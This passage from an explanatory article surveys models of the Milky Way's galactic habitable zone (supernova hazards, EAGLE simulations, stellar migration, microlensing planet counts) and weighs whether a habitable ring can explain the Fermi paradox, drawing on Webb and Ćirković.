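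Only 27 to 36 percent of the stars escaped every dangerous supernova, and the share was lowest in the inner disk. Even so, half of the habitable planets lay within about 4.4 kiloparsecs of the galactic center. About 2.7 percent of stars in the inner disk had a habitable planet, compared with 0.25 percent in the outer disk. Many inner planets were old enough to have had long gaps between supernovae.

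The higher chance per star in the inner disk depends on Gowanlock and colleagues' assumption that, above the Sun's metallicity, habitable planets become more common as steeply as giant planets do. When they considered only supernovae, the inner disk was the worst place for life, and it became the best only when they added this metallicity effect. Small planets depend much less on metals than giants do, so the advantage is probably exaggerated. The larger number of planets per unit area is more secure, because the density of stars alone favors the inner disk by a factor of eight. The best distance, 2.5 kiloparsecs, is also the inner edge of the modeled region, which stops there because the bulge overlaps the disk closer in.

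Ian Morrison and Michael Gowanlock extended this model in 2015 to look for gaps between supernovae long enough for intelligence to evolve. They found the most such gaps in the inner disk, whatever minimum length they set. By their count, the inner disk offered as many opportunities 2 billion years ago as the Sun's neighborhood does today.

Three other groups reached different results. Emanuele Spitoni and colleagues (2014) added gas flowing through the disk, which raised the number of habitable planets by 38 percent, and found the most such planets at the Sun's distance from the galactic center. Duncan Forgan and colleagues (2017) simulated the formation of the Milky Way and its neighbors and found a wide habitable zone. Within it, a star's chance of having a habitable planet rises outward, while the density of habitable planets falls. Branislav Vukotić and colleagues (2016) tracked stars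 as they moved through a simulated galaxy and counted a place as habitable only if its density of stars and rate of star formation were below set limits. They found the best conditions near the edge of the disk, and less than 1 percent of habitable planets 8 to 10 kiloparsecs from the center.

| Model | Method | Treatment of supernovae | Measure | Best region today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prantzos | Chemical history of the disk | The 2004 rule | Chance per star; density of planets | Whole disk; density highest in the inner Galaxy |
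| Gowanlock and colleagues (2011) | Individual stars | Each explosion separately | Chance per star; number of planets | About 2.5 kpc |
| Morrison and Gowanlock (2015) | Individual stars | Gaps between explosions | Number of long gaps | About 2.5 kpc |
| Spitoni and colleagues (2014) | Chemical history with gas flows | Rate compared with the Sun's area | Number of stars with habitable planets | 8 kpc |
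| Vukotić and colleagues (2016) | Simulated galaxy with moving stars | Limits on star density and star formation | Time spent in suitable places | About 16 kpc |
| Forgan and colleagues (2017) | Simulated formation of the Galaxy | Rate compared with the Sun's area | Chance per star; density of planets | 2–13 kpc |

In their review, Gowanlock and Morrison attribute much of the disagreement to how each group models supernovae. Most groups follow the 2004 model and judge each region by its supernova rate relative to the Sun's neighborhood, which tends to produce a sharp inner edge. Models that track individual explosions don't tend to produce one, because some planets in dangerous regions escape nearby explosions by chance.

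Different assumptions about metallicity may explain the disagreement, although Gowanlock and Morrison think this is unlikely. Prantzos kept the 2004 supernova rule, despite his objections to it, but changed the probabilities of forming and losing Earths, and his zone was far wider than the 2004 ring. He also used a different model of the disk's history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the metallicity assumptions.

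None of these models includes gamma-ray bursts, rare explosions that send out narrow beams and can damage ozone layers about a kiloparsec away. Gowanlock and Morrison cite estimates that a planet at the Sun's distance had a 35 to 60 percent chance of being hit by such a beam during the last billion years. But these bursts come mainly from stars with few metals, so they may occur only in the outskirts of today's Milky Way. If so, they make the outer disk more dangerous, which is the opposite of the usual pattern for supernovae.

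### Habitable time in the EAGLE simulation

Barnes and colleagues used EAGLE, a simulation of how galaxies form in a cube of space about 326 million light years across. It tracks gas, stars, dark matter and giant black holes from the early universe to the present. It cannot track individual stars, so each star particle represents a group of stars with a total mass of roughly 2 million Suns.

For each population, they multiplied the number of stars still burning hydrogen by four things:

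- the chance that a star of that metallicity has a habitable planet
- the average time since the planet formed or last lost all its life
- the probability that nothing has made it permanently uninhabitable
- a fixed but unknown probability that life arises in a given period on a habitable planet

They then divided out the unknown probability of life, leaving the amount of "habitable time" that a galaxy has produced. They expressed this per unit mass of stars, so it is closer to a chance per star than to a count of planets.

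The model includes five hazards. The first two are the explosions of massive stars and of white dwarfs, which kill all life within 0.3 parsecs and permanently ruin planets within 0.01 parsecs. A gamma-ray burst kills all life within 12 parsecs and permanently ruins planets within 0.4 parsecs, but only on planets in its beam. A passing star can pull a planet into a very elongated orbit or out of its system. The fifth hazard is a quasar, a giant black hole that shines intensely as it swallows gas. Its radiation can strip away a planet's atmosphere over millions of years.

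Habitable time per unit mass of stars had a broad peak between about 1 and 10 kiloparsecs from the center. It fell farther out, where there were too few metals to make planets, and declined only mildly closer in. The Sun, at 8.2 kiloparsecs, is inside the peak but in no special part of it. These results average many galaxies, with total masses from about a tenth to ten times the Milky Way's, so they don't describe the Milky Way specifically. The simulation also smooths gravity over distances of up to 700 parsecs, which limits what it can show near the center.

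Barnes and colleagues kept Lineweaver's 2001 curve so that their results could be compared with earlier work, but the curve probably underestimates how many Earths orbit metal-rich stars. These stars are most common toward the centers of galaxies, so a more realistic curve would probably make the inner regions look even more habitable.

By one estimate, only about 0.1 percent of stars in the present Milky Way have ever experienced an extinction event from an explosion or a passing star. The danger was much greater in the early universe, when supernovae killed all life on an average planet nearly once per billion years. Passing stars have been the greater threat during the last 5 to 6 billion years, but they affect fewer than about one planet in 10,000 per billion years.

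The 0.1 percent figure excludes quasars. In the simulation, quasars stripped the atmospheres from 5 to 30 percent of planets in galaxies with at least the Milky Way's total mass. Barnes and colleagues found this surprisingly high and suspected that black holes in the model take in too much gas or stay active too long.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure also depends on the assumed danger distance. If supernovae caused all of these extinction events, increasing the radius from 0.3 to 8 parsecs would raise the average from one event per thousand stars to about 19 per star. The simulation is therefore good evidence that supernovae do not wipe out all life across the inner Galaxy, but it does not test whether repeated ozone loss keeps animals from evolving there. A referee suggested treating a planet as uninhabited after each event for a period that depends on the event's severity,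 but Barnes and colleagues left this for future work.

Results of this kind can also depend on the simulation used. An earlier study using the Illustris simulation identified small, metal-rich galaxies as a second type of galaxy that was promising for life. Mitrašinović, Vukotić and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the bimodality of galactic habitability in IllustrisTNG*, repeated the analysis with an improved version of the simulation and stricter checks, and most of the effect disappeared. EAGLE also has known errors in the metallicities of small galaxies, though these matter less for galaxies like ours.

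### Stars that move

The gravity of the spiral arms and the central bar can move stars inward or outward by several kiloparsecs, a process called radial migration. Most of these models leave this out and assume that a star stays at the distance from the galactic center where it formed. A migrating star keeps its original metal content but enters a region with a different supernova rate. A planet could therefore form in the metal-rich inner disk and spend most of its life in the outer disk, where supernovae are rarer.

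Gowanlock and colleagues left out stellar migration because they expected it to flatten the metallicity gradient only modestly. They also found no region where supernovae made life impossible, so a star that moved inward could still have a habitable planet. Migration matters much more if the habitable zone is a narrow ring, since stars can cross its edges. Gowanlock and Morrison suggest that metal-rich stars moving outward may partly explain why Vukotić and colleagues found the outskirts so favorable.

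The Sun may have migrated. In 2018, Ivan Minchev and colleagues estimated from the Sun's age and metallicity that it formed about 7.3 kiloparsecs from the galactic center. Junichi Baba, Takuji Tsujimoto and Takayuki Saitoh (2024), in *Solar System Migration Points to a Renewed Concept*, favored a birthplace near 5 kiloparsecs and simulated how the bar or the spiral arms could have carried the Sun outward. They proposed replacing the habitable zone with "galactic habitable orbits", which account for the dangers a star meets along its whole path.

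These estimates depend on a reconstruction of how metals were distributed in the Galaxy 4.6 billion years ago. If the Sun formed about 5 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's center, Earth, the only planet known to have animals, would have formed well outside the 2004 ring. That birthplace would also explain why the Sun is somewhat rich in metals for its age and present position, without reference to what life needs. The Sun's present neighborhood would then be a weaker standard for safe exposure to supernovae, since Earth would have spent part of its history closer to the center.

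### Counting planets across the Galaxy

Astronomers can test part of the theory by measuring how common planets are at different distances from the center of the galaxy. Most known planets orbit stars too near the Sun for this, but gravitational microlensing can find planets thousands of light years away. When one star passes in front of another, its gravity briefly magnifies the light of the star behind it. A planet orbiting the nearer star can cause an additional, shorter change in brightness.

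Naoki Koshimoto and colleagues (2021), in *No Large Dependence of Planet Frequency on Galactocentric Distance*, compared planets found by microlensing with a model of the Galaxy's stars. They assumed that the share of stars with planets varies as a power of distance from the Galactic center, and found an exponent of 0.2 ± 0.4, so planets could be anywhere from about 20 percent less common to twice as common at 8 kiloparsecs as at 2.5. This suggests that the inner Galaxy has plenty of planets. However, the sample was small, and microlensing mainly finds cold planets far from their stars, many of them much larger than Earth.

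NASA designed the Roman Space Telescope to find more than a thousand planets by microlensing toward the galactic center, including some with about Earth's mass. A sample of that size could show much more precisely whether planets become rarer toward the center. Most of the planets would still be cold, though, and the sample could not show whether supernovae had harmed any life on them.

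## Whether a habitable ring explains the silence

### The zone's place among the answers

The physicist Stephen Webb has collected answers to the Fermi paradox in two editions of a popular book, with fifty in *Where Is Everybody?* (2002) and seventy-five in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... Where Is Everybody?* (2015). Both editions sort the answers into three groups: aliens are here, they exist but we have yet to hear from them, or they do not exist. The second edition has no separate solution for the galactic habitable zone. Webb discusses it briefly at the end of Solution 57, "Continuously Habitable Zones Are Narrow", which belongs to the third group and is mainly about how close to its star a planet must stay to keep liquid water.

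Webb accepts that the zone may contain as few as 20 percent of the Galaxy's stars, but doubts that a reduction of that size could help resolve the paradox. He cites an analysis of Kepler data suggesting that about one in five Sun-like stars has an Earth-sized planet in its habitable zone, which would mean billions of such planets in the Galaxy. If only a fifth of them were in the galactic zone, there would still be at least hundreds of millions.

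In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković classifies answers to the paradox by the assumption each one gives up. What he calls solipsist answers, such as the idea that we live in a simulation, give up the assumption that the world is roughly as it appears. Rare Earth answers give up the Copernican principle. Catastrophic answers, in which something has so far prevented other civilizations from spreading, give up gradualism, the assumption that present processes are a good guide to the past.

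Ćirković lists a large moon, a protective Jupiter and radioactive elements among the Rare Earth conditions, but not the galactic habitable zone, which he mentions among recent advances that make the paradox more serious. Duncan Forgan, who had simulated the zone himself, took the more conventional approach of putting it under Rare Earth solutions in *Solving Fermi's Paradox*. Ćirković and Forgan emphasize different results of the same research. The ring helps to explain the silence by reducing the number of stars that could have complex life, but many of those stars are much older than the Sun, which makes the silence harder to explain.

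### How many stars the ring leaves

Suppose the 2004 ring is correct, despite later models that widen or move it, and every planet outside it is dead. The Milky Way has an estimated 100 billion to 400 billion stars. If it has about 300 billion and the ring contains 10 percent of them, the ring has about 30 billion stars.

The expected number of other civilizations is then 30 billion times the probability that a star in the ring has produced one. For this number to be less than one, the probability must be below 1 in 30 billion. Without the ring, it would have to be below 1 in 300 billion. The ring therefore reduces the expected number by a factor of ten, and other conditions must reduce it by a further factor of 30 billion.

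If the expected number of other civilizations were one, we would probably not be alone. The chance of at least one other would be 63 percent, assuming civilizations arise independently. To be 95 percent sure that there are none, the expected number must be about 0.05, which requires each star in the ring to have a 1 in 600 billion chance of producing a civilization.

Even the factor of ten overstates the reduction, because 32 percent of the suitable systems in the 2004 model lie outside the contour. If the contour contains 10 percent of the stars, a star inside it is about 19 times as likely to be suitable as a star outside, but there are nine times as many stars outside. The galaxy then has about one-seventh as many suitable systems as it would if every star were as likely to be suitable as those in the contour. Some of that reduction comes from excluding young stars, not from location.

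Gonzalez and colleagues, the original proponents, described a wider zone in their magazine article. They placed it between 4.5 and 11.5 kiloparsecs from the center, where newly formed stars have 60 to 200 percent of the Sun's metallicity. They estimated that this region has about 20 percent of the Galaxy's stars, so counting only those stars reduces the number of candidates by a factor of about five.

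### Why the contour cannot show that life is rare

The contour of the 2004 ring encloses the places and times most suitable for complex life relative to the rest, so the small share of stars inside it does not show that complex life is rare.

Suppose that complex life arises in a fraction k of suitable systems. The number of inhabited systems in each place and the total for the Galaxy are then both k times the number of suitable ones, so k cancels out when the model calculates each place's share of the total. The contour would be in the same place whether k were large enough to give the Galaxy a billion inhabited planets, with 680 million of them originating inside the contour, or so small that the expected number was one in a thousand galaxies.

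Lineweaver and colleagues wrote that they did not assume complex life to be probable, and that their result should hold "whether life is rare or common in the Galaxy". The wider of their two contours encloses 95 percent of the suitable systems, but neither contour marks a point where life becomes impossible. A model of this kind can suggest where to look for complex life, but estimating how much there is requires a value for k, which is unknown.

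### A head start of a billion years

Ćirković's use of the age results does not require a value for k either. In *Fermi's Paradox*, he uses Lineweaver's 2001 estimate to say that the average Earth-like planet is 1.9 billion years older than Earth. That estimate was for the whole universe, and the 2004 figure for the ring is smaller, about 1 billion years.

The smaller figure is enough for his argument. In a review of Webb's first edition, *If The Universe Is Teeming With Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?* (2005), Ćirković calculates that a ship traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. A civilization with a head start of a billion years would have had time to cross it a hundred times. In *Permanence*, an essay on another answer to the paradox, he points out that a billion years ago Earth had only very simple organisms. He asks whether, if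 our planet is typical, we should be about as primitive compared with the average civilization as those organisms are compared with us.

The ring's age distribution makes it unlikely that we are first unless there are very few others. In the 2004 model, about 75 percent of the stars with complex life are older than the Sun. If the ring had ten other civilizations around stars drawn at random from this group, the probability that all ten were younger than the Sun would be one quarter to the tenth power, or about one in a million. With only one other civilization, the probability would be one in four.

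This calculation assumes that a star's age is a good guide to when its civilization appeared. If the time complex life needs to develop varies much more than the 2004 model assumes, some civilizations around young stars will be older than some around old stars. But wider variation would also give the civilizations that developed fastest an even longer head start.

The problem does not depend on the model's average, because it also arises for individual stars. Webb cites HIP 102152, a star about 250 light years away that closely resembles the Sun in temperature and composition but is about 3.6 billion years older. Nobody knows whether it has an Earth-like planet. If it does, and life there developed at the same pace as here, its inhabitants have had more than enough time to reach us.

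The ring also would not keep civilizations apart once they can travel. Its boundaries mark where animals can evolve over billions of years, but a colony needs only a place that is safe for as long as it stays. A dangerous supernova every few million years might prevent intelligence from evolving on a planet but would hardly deter settlers who planned to stay for ten thousand years. Webb adds that a civilization that has settled the stars within about 30 light years of its home could survive a supernova there.

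Travelers who never left the ring could still reach all of it. The most distant point on a circle 8 kiloparsecs from the galactic center is about 25 kiloparsecs away along the curve, or 82,000 light years. At 1 percent of the speed of light, that journey takes about 8 million years.

Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed an answer based on where civilizations go instead of where they begin. A computer can process more information with the same energy when it is colder, so they suggested that advanced civilizations, which may consist largely of machines, would move to the cold outer edge of the Galaxy. This could explain why we don't see them near the Sun. But like other answers based on motive, it requires nearly all civilizations to want the same thing, and Ćirković acknowledges this weakness.

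### The zone as one factor among many

Defenders of the zone can reply that they never expected it to explain the silence alone. The Rare Earth hypothesis multiplies many conditions together, so even a modest factor lowers the product. Webb used the zone this way in his first edition, where he concluded that we are alone in the Galaxy. Anthony Williams's review *Where is Everybody?* sets out Webb's steps, which start from 100 billion stars.

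| Condition | Share that meets it | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Star is in the galactic habitable zone | 1 in 5 | 20 billion stars |
| Star is like the Sun | 1 in 20 | 1 billion stars |
| A rocky planet stays at the right temperature for billions of years | 1 in 100 | 10 million planets |
| Life begins | 1 in 20 | 500,000 |
| Life escapes a catastrophic extinction | 4 in 5 | 400,000 |
| Complex cells evolve | 1 in 40 | 10,000 |
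| Tools, high intelligence and language evolve | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Without the first row, the calculation would end with five civilizations instead of one. A factor of five can decide whether we are alone when the other conditions have already brought the number this low. The zone can do no more than that, and even this requires the other figures to be accurate to within a factor of five. The figures for the biological steps are guesses, and an error of a factor of a hundred in any of them would matter far more than the zone.

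Multiplying the conditions can also count the same obstacle twice. Stars outside the zone are unsuitable partly because they have too few metals to form rocky planets and partly because supernovae may destroy life there. A calculation that then removes stars without rocky planets and planets with catastrophic extinctions may remove some of the same cases again.

In the 2015 edition, Webb replaced this calculation because he was unhappy with it, though he kept the conclusion. His argument now relies mainly on biology and no longer needs a habitable ring. He grants that there are many suitable planets, but thinks complex cells, intelligence and technology may each be very unlikely to evolve.

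A second reply is that the real zone may be much smaller than the 2004 ring. Lineweaver and colleagues listed factors they had left out, including encounters with giant gas clouds, the shape of a star's orbit and early outbursts from the galactic nucleus. They expected these to make their 10 percent an upper limit. Gonzalez and colleagues thought the known dangers implied a fairly broad zone with fuzzy edges, but that the zone could be very narrow if a star also had to orbit near the corotation circle, where it seldom crosses the spiral arms.

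Further constraints would have to be extremely strict to explain the silence. A constraint that excluded 99 percent of the ring's stars would still leave 300 million. A very narrow ring would also be hard to reconcile with stellar migration, which Centauri Dreams' *Redefining the Galactic Habitable Zone* (2024) treats as a reason to give up fixed zones.

Some proposed constraints have little to do with distance from the galactic center. Gonzalez and colleagues cite an estimate by John Bally's group that only about 10 percent of young stars escape intense ultraviolet light from massive neighbors. This light erodes the disks in which planets form and makes giant planets less likely. If complex life needs a Jupiter, this would reduce the number of candidate stars by another factor of ten. That would support the Rare Earth hypothesis but not a habitable ring, because the reduction would come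 from the crowded conditions in which stars are born.

### Catastrophes that delay life everywhere

Galactic dangers could also have erased the head start. James Annis suggested in 1999 that gamma-ray bursts, which were more frequent in the past, repeatedly destroyed complex life across the Galaxy, so it had to evolve again each time. As the bursts became rarer, the gaps between them grew long enough for intelligence to evolve. Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić developed the idea in 2008, comparing the change to a phase transition, like water freezing. In their account, the Galaxy goes from nearly dead to full of intelligent life in about the time colonization takes, and we are living during the change.

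Restricting habitability to a ring rules out some stars, but planets around the rest keep their full head start on Earth. A delay common to the whole galaxy shortens that head start everywhere, including inside the ring, so thousands of civilizations could exist without any being old enough to have reached us. Because the same cause acts on many planets at once, this explanation does not require a separate misfortune for each civilization. Ćirković regards that as a major advantage over explanations such as nuclear self-destruction.

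Webb includes Annis's idea in Solution 60, "The Galaxy is a Dangerous Place", which he groups with the answers in which extraterrestrial civilizations do not exist. Ćirković had objected to the same choice in his review of the first edition, because Webb wrote that Annis's hypothesis allows for tens of thousands of civilizations at about our stage. The classification matters because searching for signals is worthwhile if Annis is right, while a Rare Earth answer gives little reason to search.

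Webb doubts that gamma-ray bursts can sterilize a whole galaxy. Most of a burst's energy arrives in less than a minute, so it directly strikes only one side of a planet. A burst that damages ozone layers up to a kiloparsec away could affect at most about 3 square kiloparsecs of the disk. The 2004 ring covers about 100, so resetting all of it would take dozens of bursts, and more if their beams are narrow.

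The delay would also have to be almost the same everywhere. Animals have lived on Earth continuously for more than 500 million years, so any event that wiped out animals across the Galaxy must be older than that. If evolution on another planet then ran just 2 percent faster than it did here, a civilization there would be 10 million years ahead of us, long enough to cross the Galaxy. Ćirković acknowledges that some places would escape by chance and keep their older life. Like other answers to the paradox, this one fails if even one old civilization survives and spreads. Unlike location, timing can explain why a large number of civilizations are absent, but only if the catastrophes were far more thorough than current evidence suggests.

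### The Sun as evidence for the ring

The Sun's position near the middle of the 2004 ring can look like a successful prediction. Suppose someone had calculated a ring containing 10 percent of the stars without using information about the Sun or Earth. We would be certain to find ourselves inside it if complex life needed the ring, but would have a 10 percent chance if complex life were equally likely around every star. Finding the Sun inside would then favor the zone by a factor of ten, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence.

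The actual evidence is much weaker because Lineweaver and colleagues used the Sun as a template. A ring calculated this way would probably include the Sun even if complex life were common throughout the disk, so the Sun's position in the ring is hardly evidence that complex life is confined there.

Astronomers on a planet 4 kiloparsecs from the galactic center would face the same difficulty. If they had evolved despite several times Earth's exposure to supernovae and judged habitability by their own history, they would calculate an inner edge for the habitable zone much closer to the center than 7 kiloparsecs. They might well conclude that their star was in a favorable part of the Galaxy and ours was too far out.
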